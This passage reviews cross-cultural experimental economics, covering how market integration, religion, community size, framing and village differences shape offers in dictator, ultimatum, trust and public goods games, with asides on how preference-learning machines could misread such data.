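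To measure market integration, the team estimated the share of each household's calories that came from the market rather than from its own farming, hunting or fishing. They averaged these shares within each community, partly to smooth out day-to-day variation and partly because they think of norms as shared by a community. They then used this average and whether the player was Christian or Muslim to predict individual offers, controlling for the player's age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

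| | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Third-party punishment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of population averages (% of stake) | 26–47 | 25–51 | 20–43 |
| Increase in offer per percentage point of purchased calories | 0.17 | 0.098 | 0.11 |
| Increase in offer for Christians and Muslims | 6.4 | 10.4 | 0.45 |
| Share of individual variance explained by all nine variables | 10% | 14% | 10% |

If one community buys 70 percent of its calories and another buys 50 percent, the model predicts that dictators in the first will give an extra 3.4 percent of the stake. The predicted difference is about 2 percent of the stake in the ultimatum game and the third-party punishment game. If one community buys all its calories and has a world religion, while the other buys none and has a local religion, the predicted gap is about 23 percentage points in the dictator game, 20 in the ultimatum game and 11 in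 the third-party punishment game. In the dictator and ultimatum games, that is nearly the whole range of the population averages.

Across the fifteen populations, purchased calories had a correlation of 0.72 with the average dictator gift, and so accounted for 52 percent of the variance in the averages. This is compatible with the 10 percent in the table because averaging cancels out most of the differences between people in the same place. Two Americans can differ far more in their giving than the average American differs from the average Hadza. An AI system that guessed a person's generosity from her community would therefore be wrong about most individuals, even though it would get the averages roughly right.

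In the first project, the Au of Papua New Guinea made high offers despite little market integration, so the team added another population from that country, the Sursurunga, to see whether the pattern was peculiar to the Au. The Au again gave generously, though they bought only 1 percent of their calories, and the Sursurunga did much the same. Henrich and colleagues reasonably left out each group in turn, because two similar groups from one country make the sample less representative. The correlation rises to 0.84 without the Au and to 0.76 without the Sursurunga. Still, the results from both groups show that people can become generous in these games without living by the market. Payoffs to cooperation were a slightly stronger predictor than the market index in the first project, but the second round's regressions do not include them.

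Other results held up. Four of the earlier populations played the ultimatum game again, and their results replicated even though some of the researchers had changed. The effect of purchased calories also remained when the team controlled for continent, which it did because neighboring peoples may share customs inherited from common ancestors.

The effect of religion did not hold under the same control. Nearly nine in ten players were Christian or Muslim, and the rest came from only a few populations. None of the Hadza belonged to a world religion, but they also bought no food and lived in the smallest communities, so any of these could explain their low offers. The team calls its conclusion about religion tentative.

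The researchers also asked whether market-integrated people offered more because they feared punishment for stingy offers. They added each population's average willingness to punish to the model, and the effect of purchased calories did not change. Nobody can punish in the dictator game, yet the effect was larger there than in the other two games. So beliefs about refusal probably don't explain why offers rise with market integration, though beliefs about what the researcher will think may still play a part, as they seemed to in Ensminger and Henrich's test in Missouri.

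In most places, dictators gave less on average in the third-party punishment game than in the plain dictator game. This puzzled the team, since the threat of punishment by a bystander should make dictators give more. Income and wealth also predicted offers, which they had not done in the dictator game, and religion no longer did. A fixed concern for the recipient would not produce this pattern, because the recipient is equally helpless in both games. The bystander may have changed what players thought the game was about, or made them feel that someone else was now responsible for fairness.

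### Community size and punishment

Market integration did not consistently predict who would punish, but community size did. The team recorded each player's minimum acceptable offer, the lowest offer, up to half the stake, that the player would not punish. In a community of 50 people, the model predicts that the most common minimum is zero, meaning that the player would not punish any offer. In a community of 5,000, it predicts that the most common minimum is half the stake.

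Henrich and colleagues had predicted this. In a small community, everyone knows who has behaved badly and can refuse to help that person later. Gossip works less well as a community grows, so people have to punish strangers directly, even when they lose something by doing so. The logarithm of community size predicted punishment better than size itself, which also fits their explanation, since models suggest that reputation becomes less effective at about that rate.

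The first project fits this pattern less well. The Hadza live in small, shifting camps, yet they had one of the highest refusal rates of any group. The second project was larger and better standardized, so its result deserves more weight, but the Hadza refusals suggest that community size is not the whole explanation.

The pattern would also mislead someone who used refusals to measure how much people mind unfairness. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who accepts even an offer of zero has an α of 0, meaning that she does not mind getting less than the other player. One who refuses 40 percent and accepts half has an α above 2, more than four times the average that Nunnari and Pozzi found. If the team's theory is right, the two may dislike unfairness equally, but the first is a villager who is used to dealing with it in ways the game does not allow.

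### Why market-integrated people might give more

The team favors the explanation that people who often trade with strangers develop norms of fair dealing because such norms make trade cheaper and safer for everyone. People then learn these norms as they grow up. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, add that people may eventually internalize the norms and come to want to deal fairly for its own sake. The norm would then be close to a value. The large effect in the dictator game supports this view, since that game doesn't reward giving.

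But causation could also run the other way. Trade with strangers is risky, so societies whose members already treat outsiders fairly may find it easier to build markets. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* (Choi and Storr, 2020), a review of the evidence, cites research showing that countries whose people trust each other more also trade more with each other. The theory in the 2010 paper partly allows for this, since it has markets and fairness norms growing together. The data cannot show which came first, and Henrich and colleagues said in the 2005 paper that they could not tell whether social structure had shaped the offers or the reverse.

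A third factor could also cause both. Hruschka and Henrich describe the Iban of Borneo, who in the nineteenth century lived in longhouses, farmed rice and took the heads of their enemies. Colonial governments then banned headhunting by force. Today many Iban work for wages alongside members of groups they once fought, attend school, follow national media, and belong to world religions. Their treatment of outsiders has changed enormously, but so has nearly everything else, so comparing the Iban then and now could not isolate the effect of markets. The second round controlled for schooling, income, wealth and community size, which helps, but it did not measure how well courts and police work or how common disease is. Hruschka and Henrich list institutions and disease among the rival explanations for why some populations favor insiders more than others.

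These explanations also differ in how quickly behavior should change. Experiments show that reminding people of death, disease or uncertainty makes them favor their own group more, at least for a while. If this insecurity causes low offers, they could rise within months of a good harvest or a new clinic, whereas norms learned in childhood should take decades to change. A machine that learned a farmer's preferences in a bad year would therefore be badly wrong about her once conditions improved if insecurity caused her low offers, but still roughly right if norms did.

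The last possibility is that the game itself favors people who are used to markets, since it involves cash and an anonymous partner, as a purchase in a shop typically does. Henrich and colleagues make this point themselves, arguing that players who know nothing about the other person cannot apply their rules for relatives, friends or people of higher rank, and must fall back on their rules for outsiders. They conclude that such experiments elicit norms for dealings between people with no lasting relationship. They add that much research presented as measuring human nature actually measures how those norms interact with human nature.

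This reading is compatible with markets teaching people to be fair to strangers, but not with market-integrated people being kinder in general. The Hadza share food throughout the camp every day, yet they gave little in these games. An IRL system that learned only from the games would infer that a Hadza player cares little about others. It might then advise her badly about her neighbors, with whom she spends nearly all her time.

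### Evidence from the Hadza and the Congo Basin

Comparing people who share a language and way of life but differ in their access to markets leaves fewer rival explanations. Stagnaro, Stibbard-Hawkes and Apicella did this in 2014 with 172 Hadza adults from fifteen camps (*Do religious and market-based institutions promote cooperation in Hadza hunter-gatherers?*). About 36 percent lived near Mangola, a village where Hadza sell things to tourists and buy food. The rest lived in remote areas to the south.

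Each person made four decisions about how to divide ten tokens, each worth a quarter of a cup of maize. The researchers used food because many Hadza had little experience of cash. In two decisions, players divided the tokens between themselves and an outsider, either a Hadza from another camp or a Datoga. The Datoga are neighboring herders with whom the Hadza have a history of sometimes violent conflict. In the other two decisions, players could keep nothing and divided the tokens between a member of their own camp and one of these two kinds of outsider, which showed whom they favored when their own gain was not at stake.

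Players gave outsiders very little, and in about half of the decisions they gave nothing. Players near the market gave 1.31 tokens on average and those in remote areas gave 1.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups gave Hadza from other camps an average of 1.52 tokens. Players near the market gave the Datoga 1.10 tokens on average, and those in remote areas gave them 0.72. The estimate for the Datoga alone is imprecise, but the evidence was clearer that market exposure mattered more for gifts to the Datoga than for gifts to other Hadza.

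This is roughly what one would expect if markets change how people treat outsiders but not how generous they are to their own people. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Stagnaro and colleagues had not planned this comparison when they collected the data, and they had only two categories of exposure. They also point out that Hadza who are friendlier to outsiders may be more inclined to move towards the market. Living near Mangola also means meeting more Datoga and other non-Hadza, which could reduce prejudice even without trade.

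The same study tested the religious explanation, since missionaries had recently become much more active in the area. Players who believed in a god who watches and punishes people gave slightly more, but the estimate was too uncertain to show a real effect. Those who had met missionaries gave slightly less. Players who mentioned a god, a soul, heaven or hell when asked what happens after death gave 39 percent more, but this estimate was uncertain too. Given these results and the effect that disappeared in the 2010 data, the evidence for the religious explanation is weak.

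Stagnaro and colleagues cite some similar evidence from Ethiopia, a 2010 study of Oromo cattle herders by Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld. Herders from more market-integrated areas were more willing to cooperate if others did. This study also compares members of one people, and it concerns cooperation rather than gifts to strangers.

A recent experiment in the Republic of the Congo raises doubts about the games themselves. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) studied how children learn to share in two villages where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. The villages had similar access to markets, so the experiment did not test the market explanation. The analysis covered 179 children and adults, who chose between keeping two candies and giving one of them to an anonymous person.

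The two peoples have very different rules about sharing. Among the BaYaka, anyone may ask for part of what another person has, and the owner should give it. The Bandongo treat resources as family property, owe shares to particular relatives, and keep track of debts. Yet in the game, BaYaka adults shared with their own people an estimated 40 percent of the time and Bandongo adults 45 percent. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for a moderate difference, but the results show no sign of the BaYaka's stronger duty to share.

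Lew-Levy and colleagues chose not to compare how much people gave to their own group with how much they gave to the other group, because they agree with Pisor and colleagues that anonymous games are less valid among people who have little to do with markets and deal mostly with people they know. If they are right, differences in offers between societies with different levels of market integration partly reflect how valid the game is in each society.

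The researchers' interviews also complicate the idea that markets make people more generous. BaYaka and Bandongo families used to treat each other as kin, exchanging meat, fish and garden crops. Villagers said that money had loosened these ties and made sharing more of a transaction. BaYaka hunters who once gave spare meat to their Bandongo partners now often hunt for Bandongo gun owners, who sell the meat to logging towns. These accounts are recollections, and the two peoples also came to live in the same villages over this period, which brought conflicts of its own. But if markets made people fairer to strangers and less generous to their friends, an anonymous dictator game would detect only the first change.

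### What would show that markets are the cause

All the comparisons so far are correlations. To show that markets cause fairness, researchers need differences in market exposure that the people themselves did not bring about, such as those created by a new road that reached some villages and missed others because of the terrain. In the first project, researchers made a similar comparison using distance from markets among the Tsimane', Au and Gnau, and found no effect. This is only weak evidence against the market explanation. Even in the second round, the Tsimane' bought only 7 percent of their calories on average, so the villages nearest to town may not have been market-integrated enough to differ from the rest.

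In a laboratory experiment, Choi and Storr had participants trade as buyers and sellers who could break their agreements. They ran two versions of the market, and traders had more chance to learn about each other in the more personal one. Each participant then played a trust game with everyone who had been on the other side of the market. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Traders in the more personal market trusted partners who had mostly kept their word more than partners who had mostly cheated. In the more impersonal market, past dealings made no difference to trust.

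The experimenters set the rules of each market, so the contrast between the two versions is good evidence that the kind of trading matters. It does not show that trading makes people fairer to strangers, because there was no comparison group without a market and participants played the trust game with people they had already dealt with. The result fits a little awkwardly with the team's theory, which gives impersonal exchange a central role. But the theory is about norms that people learn over years of growing up around markets, which a short laboratory session reproduces poorly.

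Following one population as markets reach it would be a better test, and researchers could do this with the Hadza. Stagnaro and colleagues note that by 2019, Hadza in every region reported substantial contact with outside groups and institutions. If such contact makes people more generous to outsiders, Hadza in the once remote south should now give the Datoga about as much as those near Mangola did in 2014. If they still give less, the 2014 difference probably had more to do with who chose to live near the market than with contact.

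## The same game under different local names

People may decide how to play an unfamiliar game by asking what it resembles. When 24 Orma men in Kenya played a public goods game, they recognized it at once and named it "the harambee game". A harambee is a collection that Orma households pay into when their community decides to build something, such as a road or a school. Henrich and colleagues report that every player contributed something and a quarter contributed everything.

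The Orma expect richer households to give more to a harambee, and richer players also contributed more in the game. Players who were one standard deviation wealthier contributed, on average, well over half a standard deviation more. In the ultimatum game, which the Orma did not compare to a harambee, wealth did not predict offers. If rich Orma were simply more generous, they should have given more in both games. Henrich and colleagues therefore think the players identified the kind of situation they were in and applied its rule.

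This is a sensible inference from a small sample. That sample is also the only one of the project's twelve data sets in which wealth mattered. Even if wealth never mattered, twelve independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one such result almost half the time. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the exception occurred in the one game where a local rule predicts it.

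The Orma told the researchers what the game reminded them of, but most players don't. Pisor and colleagues point out that minimal instructions leave it unclear which real-life situations players have in mind. Some researchers have therefore supplied a frame themselves and compared the results with those of the plain game.

### A bond of need among the Maasai

*The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk, 2007) describes an experiment with 50 pairs of Maasai men in Kenya. Each man received 100 shillings, about a day's wage, and Cronk tripled whatever the first player gave before the second decided how much to return. All the pairs heard the same rules, but half were also told, "This is an osotua game."

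The Maasai word osotua literally means "umbilical cord" and is used for a permanent bond between people who help each other in need. Ten men Cronk interviewed before the games agreed on almost everything about it. A partner asks only for what he really needs, and the other gives exactly that much if he can. The gift is neither a loan nor a payment, and help may flow mostly in one direction for years.

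| | Rules only | With the osotua sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First player's gift (% of his money) | 38.0 | 30.8 |
| Return the first player expected (shillings) | 89.6 | 64.0 |
| Second player's gift (% of what he then had) | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| All gifts together (%) | 35.3 | 28.2 |

So a word for a bond of giving made players give less. The overall drop is moderate, about 0.4 of a standard deviation, but the evidence for it is not strong. Cronk used one-tailed tests, which look for a change in only one direction and so require less evidence. Even by that standard, the drop in first players' gifts could be due to chance. Each day, the first 25 men to arrive played without the extra sentence and the next 25 played with it. The two groups may therefore also have differed in other ways, although their average age and number of wives were similar.

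The pattern of giving changed too. Among men who heard only the rules, those who gave more expected more back, as investors would. Among men who heard the osotua sentence, second players returned a larger share to partners who had given less, perhaps because they took a small gift as a sign of need. Economists usually treat the first player's gift as a measure of trust, but Cronk argues that the osotua players gave less because they were following a rule that calls for restraint, not because they trusted each other less.

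The extra sentence seems to have changed second players' idea of what they ought to do, because they gave less even though they moved last and had no reply to consider. First players also gave less, but they might have done so only because they expected less in return, which would be a change in beliefs.

*Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* (Lightner, Barclay and Hagen, 2017) lists a later osotua experiment by Cronk and a colleague, in which average transfers fell from 56 to 45 percent. The players included American students, and the researchers explained osotua to them before they played. If people can follow a rule they have just learned, the fact that they follow it is poor evidence of their values.

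In Gerkey's *Cooperation in context* (2013), naming a cooperative institution also did not increase cooperation among salmon fishers and reindeer herders in Kamchatka, in the far east of Russia. Lightner and colleagues report that players contributed 97 percent of their money in a plain public goods game, and 86 percent when Gerkey named the game after the collectives that organize local fishing and herding. Starting at 97 percent left little room for an increase, but it doesn't explain the decrease. Gerkey found that the frame changed how players' contributions related to their expectations, so part of the decrease may have come from beliefs about other players.

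### Gifts and fines among the Samburu

A local institution can also shape play when the researcher hasn't mentioned it. In *Gifts or Entitlements*, Lesorogol (2014) ran the standard games with Samburu herders in Kenya, who speak the same language as the Maasai. About 30 responders in the ultimatum game said which offers they would refuse, and 30 bystanders in the third-party punishment game said which they would punish.

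| Offer (% of stake) | Responders who would refuse | Bystanders who would punish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 93% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 20 | 10% | 40% |

Two-thirds of responders would have accepted an offer of zero, even though refusing it cost them nothing. Nearly all bystanders would have given up 10 of their 50 shillings to punish. Students in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, however, punished unfairness to themselves much more readily than unfairness to someone else.

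Lesorogol explains the difference by what each role resembles in Samburu life. Councils of elders regularly fine people who break grazing rules, steal, or assault others, so a third party who imposes a fine is familiar. A responder, however, may see the offer as a gift, and the Samburu rarely refuse gifts. Older players, who enforce rules more in daily life, were also more willing to punish low offers.

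This is an interpretation, since Lesorogol did not vary the frame in these games, but a fixed dislike of inequality explains the results badly. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who accepts zero does not mind getting less than the other player, so most Samburu would be indifferent to unfair treatment of themselves yet pay to punish unfair treatment of strangers.

Players can also interpret the same game differently. Some responders refused offers of the whole stake, saying that the two players should share it evenly. Lesorogol infers that these responders thought the money belonged to both players, while others thought it belonged to the proposer, who could give away as little as she liked. Lesorogol had earlier presented a dictator game to Samburu players as a matter of sharing meat, and she thought that familiar norms may have guided them without their noticing.

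### The reputation of the Ik

The Ik of northeastern Uganda were once famous for selfishness. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them in the 1960s and described them in *The Mountain People* (1972) as a people made loveless by their culture. In *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020) think that he may have reported accurately what he saw, but that he was there during a severe famine. During fieldwork between 2016 and 2018, Townsend found Ik households sharing food every day. Turnbull had mistaken the effects of famine for the Ik's values, even though he watched them for far longer than any economic game lasts.

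Townsend and colleagues also ran dictator games with 120 Ik adults, 30 in each of four versions. The stake was about a day's wage. In the plain version, players gave an average of 23 percent to an unnamed member of their community. In the second, the researchers told players the recipient was in need, perhaps old and hungry. The third began with questions about the Earth spirits, which many Ik believe bring misfortune to people who don't share. The fourth combined the questions about spirits with the needy recipient.

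Only the combined version clearly raised giving. If its coefficient of 0.346 is standardized, as such figures usually are, it corresponds to about 20 percentage points more than in the plain game. With 30 players in each version, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects of the other two.

The frames also changed more than the description of the game. When the researchers said that the recipient was in need, they later gave the money to an elderly person, so players faced a different choice. A player who cared only about herself might also give more after a reminder of the spirits, because she expected them to punish her otherwise. The increase could reflect concern for the needy, a norm of sharing or a belief about the consequences, and researchers cannot tell which from the gifts alone.

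### Bankers and customers

Lightner and colleagues suspected that most frames had modest effects because players had to guess too much from a single sentence. They wrote detailed descriptions of a situation and gave them to people who played the ultimatum game online for a $1 stake. About two-thirds of the players were American.

Some players received only the standard rules. Others read that the proposer was a customer exchanging currency and that her offer was the bank's fee. A third group read that the proposer was the banker and that her offer was what the customer would receive after the fee. A fourth group read that the money was a bonus to split fairly.

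| Version | Average offer (% of stake) |
|---|---|
| Standard rules | 42 |
| Proposer is the customer | 19 |
| Proposer is the banker | 82 |
| Bonus to split | 45 |

Among the 228 proposers analyzed, customers offered about 1.1 standard deviations less than proposers in the standard game, and bankers offered about 2.0 standard deviations more. The 63-point gap between customers and bankers is about twice the range of average offers across the fifteen small-scale societies, even though the rules and payoffs were the same in every version.

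The bankers and the customers were applying the same rule, that a bank keeps a small fee, but an onlooker who saw only the money would think the bankers were very generous and the customers very stingy. When Lightner and colleagues asked players what fee would be fair in real life, the average answer was about 8 percent.

The descriptions came close to telling players what to offer, and with only a dollar at stake, going along cost them little. So the experiment is good evidence that a frame can overwhelm whatever else guides an offer, but not that the slight hints in ordinary instructions do. Results in the bonus version hardly differed from those in the standard game, perhaps because many of these players already treated the standard game as a windfall to share.

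### When a new name changes nothing

In the best-known framing result, American students playing a simple public goods game were more than twice as likely to cooperate when the experimenters called it the "Community Game" as when they called it the "Wall Street Game", Lightner and colleagues report. Other researchers have since found differences in the same direction with other names, though their experiments were not exact repeats of the original. In a 1999 experiment that Henrich and colleagues cite, players contributed less to a joint investment than to a social event with the same payoffs. In another, which Lightner and colleagues list, online players contributed 57 percent in a "teamwork game" and 41 percent in a "paying taxes game".

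In such games, the name may work by changing what players expect of one another. Someone who is willing to cooperate only if others do will contribute more to a Community Game because she thinks others will. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2013), in *Do people care about social context*, removed this possibility by using dictator games, in which only one person makes a decision. In three large experiments, the frame did not change people's behavior. This is strong evidence that a new label alone need not change how generous people are, and it suggests that beliefs about other players produce much of the effect in group games.

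Wording can matter in a dictator game when it changes whose money players think they are dividing. *Mine, Ours or Yours* reports a classroom experiment with three sets of standard instructions. Recipients got 52 percent of the money on average when the instructions led players to see the task as dividing money, and 35 percent when players saw it as a test of generosity. Instructions in the first cross-cultural project differed in the same way. Henrich and colleagues note that this difference in wording has had no significant effect in ultimatum games, which were the project's main concern. It may matter more in dictator games, where recipients cannot reject the offer.

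Henrich and colleagues' main argument against large framing effects compares a change in percentage points with a percent increase. Presenting the ultimatum game as a sale changes students' offers by about 10 percentage points. Offers in Los Angeles are 85 percent higher than among the Machiguenga, but that is a difference of about 22 points, so it is roughly twice the framing effect, not eight times. The frames that Lightner and colleagues used changed offers by more than this.

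The effect of a frame also varies between societies. Henrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which reducing anonymity made Chinese students much more cooperative but had no effect on Canadians, and another in which certain frames strongly affected Japanese students but not Americans. So researchers cannot measure a framing effect once, subtract it from the difference between two societies and attribute the remainder to culture. Part of the difference is what the same words bring to mind in each society, and cash and anonymity may likewise have particular associations for people used to markets.

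### Measuring what people consider appropriate

A researcher can explain any behavior after the fact by supposing that some norm called for it. Krupka and Weber's method avoids this problem by measuring the norm separately from the behavior. Respondents read a description of a situation and the actions a person could take in it, then rate how socially appropriate each action would be. The researchers pay a respondent if her rating matches the most common rating among other respondents.

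A respondent who is paid for matching other people's answers does best by predicting those answers rather than stating her own opinion. If people share a rule, they can match most easily by reporting it. A farmer who is tired of her village's custom of giving away a third of any windfall would still rate a gift of a third as appropriate, because she knows her neighbors will. The method can therefore detect a shared rule but cannot show how many people endorse it. An average rating can also hide disagreement. If half of a village sees an offer as a gift and the other half sees it as something owed, the average will describe neither view.

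Researchers then use the ratings in a model of choice:

u(a) = v(money) + γ·N(a | situation)

Here u(a) is how much a person wants to take action a, v(money) is how much she values the money she would keep, and N(a | situation) is how appropriate people consider that action in that situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The weight γ is how much she cares about acting appropriately. If γ is zero, she maximizes her money.

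Suppose a woman has 100 units of money, values each at 1, and has a γ of 40. She can hand over nothing, 25 or 50. One day a neighbor asks her to contribute to a new school, and the next day a money changer asks her for a fee. The ratings in this example are invented.

| She hands over | N for the school | u for the school | N for the fee | u for the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 0.5 | 100 + 20 = 120 |
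| 25 | 0 | 75 + 0 = 75 | 0 | 75 + 0 = 75 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 + 40 = 90 | −0.5 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

She gives half of her money to the school and nothing to the money changer, although γ and how much she likes money are the same on both days. Anyone whose γ is above 25 would give half to the school. But nobody would pay the fee, whatever their γ, so we can't learn from that choice how much a person respects norms.

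An observer who leaves N out has to explain both choices by the woman's feelings about money and inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, giving half implies a β above 1/2, and keeping everything implies a β below 1/2. The observer would wrongly conclude that her values changed overnight or that she is inconsistent.

A machine that used IRL without N would make bad choices for her. If it had learned only from her dealings with the money changer, it would give nothing to the school, which is worth 60 to her instead of 90. If it had learned only from the school collection, it would give the money changer 50, which is worth 30 to her instead of 120. Paying 25 each time would give her 75 on both days, less than she could have had on either.

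An observer can make the same mistake when comparing societies. Two people with the same γ may play the same game very differently because their neighbors consider different things appropriate. An observer who ignored this would call one of them kinder.

A machine cannot recover γ from choices alone, even with N in the model. γ and N appear only as a product, so a γ of 40 with these ratings predicts the same choices as a γ of 80 with ratings half as large. The machine needs the ratings from another source, such as Krupka and Weber's method. Even then, comparing γ between societies is risky, because people in one place may use the ends of a rating scale more freely than people in another.

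### Is respect for norms stable?

The model suggests that people's behavior may change between situations because the norms change, while each person's respect for norms (γ) stays the same. If so, a machine could learn γ once for each person and separately learn what people consider appropriate in each new situation.

*Using social norms to explain giving behavior* is the most direct test of this among dictator-game experiments. The same participants gave money to an anonymous student and to a charity, and said what they thought the norm was in each case. Both the gifts and the perceived norms changed with the recipient. The weight that participants put on following the norm did not differ detectably between the two recipients, as one would expect if γ is stable.

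Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019), in *Rhetoric matters*, also studied dictator games in the laboratory, but varied how they described them. They conclude that wording evokes norms, which then influence what people choose. This can be consistent with the null results of Dreber and colleagues, because in the model a new description changes giving only if it changes N. If Dreber and colleagues' labels didn't change people's views of what was appropriate, the model predicts no effect on giving. Ratings of how appropriate each action is under each label could test this.

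However, a student and a charity are not very different recipients, so a γ that stays the same across two dictator games might change at a village collection or in a market. γ might also depend on who is watching. In Ensminger and Henrich's test, hiding gifts from the researcher mattered more in rural Missouri than among Kenyan herders. In the model's terms, hiding the gifts either lowered the Missourians' γ or changed what they thought was appropriate.

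A better test would have the same Maasai men play Cronk's trust game with and without the osotua sentence, while other Maasai rate the possible gifts in each version. If γ is stable, a man's choices in one version, together with the ratings, should predict his choices in the other.

Even a stable γ would not show which norms a person wants to keep. A machine could assign the same γ to a farmer who resents a custom of giving and to a neighbor who would give even without the custom.

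## Differences between villages of one people

If people follow shared rules when they play economic games, an observer needs to know how widely each rule is shared. A researcher who visits only one village cannot tell whether her results reflect a custom of the whole people, a custom of that village, or something else about the place, such as its size. In *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011), the anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace argued that most cross-cultural experiments had this flaw. They tested how much it matters by running the same experiments in many villages of one people, the Pahari Korwa of central India.

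### The Pahari Korwa

Lamba and Mace ran a public goods game for money in sixteen villages, along with a second task in which people shared out salt. Differences between villages accounted for about 4 percent of the variance in money contributions. They considered this comparable to the 12 percent of variance in ultimatum game offers accounted for by differences between the fifteen societies in the first cross-cultural project.

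The project's researchers, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), wrote in a critical reply, *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, that different variables predicted behavior in the two tasks. Contributions of money varied with a player's age and with how many guests the player had invited to a festival, a number Lamba and Mace used to measure social networks. Decisions about salt varied with how many adult sisters a player had and with village size, and people in larger villages cooperated less.

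Lamba and Mace tested dozens of variables, enough for a few to appear significant by chance, and none predicted behavior in both tasks. So the evidence that the villages differed is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation.

Lamba and Mace (2013), in *The evolution of fairness*, studied the ultimatum game in 21 Pahari Korwa villages. They defined a fairness norm as a culturally transmitted equilibrium in which proposers and responders have matching expectations. If the whole people shared such a norm, villages should play alike, and offers should rise and fall with what responders demand. They found that villages played differently and that offers did not follow responders' demands.

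The first finding is strong evidence against a single Pahari Korwa rule about what to offer, though each village might still have its own. The second counts against village rules as Lamba and Mace defined them, because those would also make offers rise and fall with what responders demand. But it does not rule out a village custom of offering a fixed share regardless of what responders would accept, since that custom would not produce this pattern.

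### The Tsimane'

Michael Gurven had already found large differences between villages of the Tsimane' in Bolivia. *Economic Games Among the Amazonian Tsimane* (Gurven, 2004) reports two games he ran in 1999 in five villages of 40 to 70 people. Two of the villages were close to the market town of San Borja, and the other three were several days away by canoe.

| Village | Location | Average ultimatum offer (%) | Average public goods contribution (%) |
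|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Mendez | Near town | 42 | 63 |
| Cachuela | Distant | 41 | 27 |
| Ocuña | Distant | 39 | 61 |
| Catumare | Distant | 37 | 60 |
| La Pampita | Near town | 29 | 51 |

The villages with the highest and lowest ultimatum offers were both near the town, so access to markets cannot explain the gap between them. Contributions to the public good varied by 36 points across villages, almost as much as the 43 points across the six societies that played this game in the first project. Players in Cachuela made the second-highest ultimatum offers but by far the lowest contributions to the public good, so the village cannot be described as simply generous or selfish. Of all the variables Gurven examined, a player's village was the best predictor.

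Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008), in *Culture sometimes matters*, looked for the cause in nine other Tsimane' villages, where 211 people decided how much to give in a dictator game. Average gifts ranged from 28 percent in Jerusalem to 51 percent in Chacal. La Cruz is close to Jerusalem on the same logging road, yet people there gave 50 percent. Differences in wealth, contact with outsiders and immediate need for cash did not explain the gaps between villages.

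The researchers also asked villagers to guess what others in their village had given. People in more generous villages tended to guess higher, with a correlation of about 0.5 between average guess and average gift across the nine villages. Villagers' stated views of a fair gift explained only part of the differences. Gurven and colleagues concluded that the gifts probably reflected local expectations, not stable differences in norms of fairness. In *The Tsimane' Rarely Punish*, Gurven later described these expectations as fluctuating.

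This explanation fits some villages better than others. The average guess was 33 percent in Jerusalem and 32 percent in La Cruz, so expectations cannot explain why La Cruz gave 22 points more. The difference may instead have come from the session. The researchers taught the rules to each village as a group, so a confusing example or a remark from the crowd could have influenced everyone there at once. To distinguish the effects of the village from those of the session, researchers would have to hold several sessions in each village, preferably months apart.

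After the private game, the same people played again knowing that the researchers would announce everyone's gift. The average gift rose from 41 to 45 percent, but gifts did not become more alike. If each village had a firm rule that people were breaking in private, the announcement should have led them to follow it and give similar amounts.

### The defense of the cultural explanation

In their reply to Lamba and Mace, Henrich and colleagues first point out that they had sampled more than one community at 8 of the 15 sites in their first project and 11 of the 16 in their second. This let them divide the variance in the second project's results into differences between sites and differences between communities at the same site.

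| Measure | Between sites | Between communities within a site |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game gifts | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Ultimatum game offers | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Third-party punishment game offers | 10% | 4.3% |
| Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | 29.5% | 1.8% |
| Lowest offer left unpunished by a third party | 37.9% | 2.8% |

In the ultimatum game, 89 percent of the variance between communities (23.5 out of 26.5) lay between sites, so one village was usually a fair stand-in for its people. This is a good answer to the charge that village differences had been mistaken for cultural ones. In the dictator game, which is supposed to be the purer measure of generosity, the figure was only 70 percent, and nearly a third of the variance lay between villages at the same site.

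Henrich and colleagues also object to comparing a public goods game with an ultimatum game. Among the Tsimane', differences between villages made up 27 percent of the variance in the public goods game but only 13 percent in the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues infer that the Pahari Korwa's 4 percent would correspond to about 2 percent in an ultimatum game, a sixth of the 12 percent between societies. Basing such a correction on five villages of one people is risky. The Tsimane' figures also support Lamba and Mace, because the 13 percent between five villages is as large as the 12 percent between fifteen societies. Part of that 13 percent is probably noise, however, since chance alone would produce about 6 percent with 70 proposers in five villages.

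The rest of the dispute is about what a cultural explanation predicts. Henrich and colleagues say people can share a norm and still behave differently because their circumstances differ. Norms can also adapt to local conditions, so an effect of ecology does not rule out an effect of culture. If a game brings no norm to mind, they expect kinship, self-interest and other influences to matter more, and villages to differ as a result.

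These are reasonable points, but they make the theory hard to test, because similar behavior across villages would be evidence of a shared norm, while different behavior could mean the game hadn't evoked one. Krupka and Weber's method, which pays people to match one another's ratings of what is appropriate, could help. If no norm applied, villagers would have trouble matching their ratings.

One of the first project's comparisons shows that a people is not always the right unit. An Au village and a Gnau village in Papua New Guinea, only 1.5 kilometers apart, made ultimatum offers that did not differ significantly, although the two peoples speak different languages. By contrast, neighbors in Jerusalem and La Cruz play very differently even though they belong to the same people.

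The disagreement remains unsettled. In its *Reply to van Hoorn*, Henrich's team acknowledged that causal claims about human behavior are difficult to test but argued that several kinds of evidence supported theirs. Lamba (2016) argued in *The empirical evidence that does not support cultural group selection models* that advocates of the cultural theory had left out important evidence against it.

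### Shared norms and cooperation in Kenya

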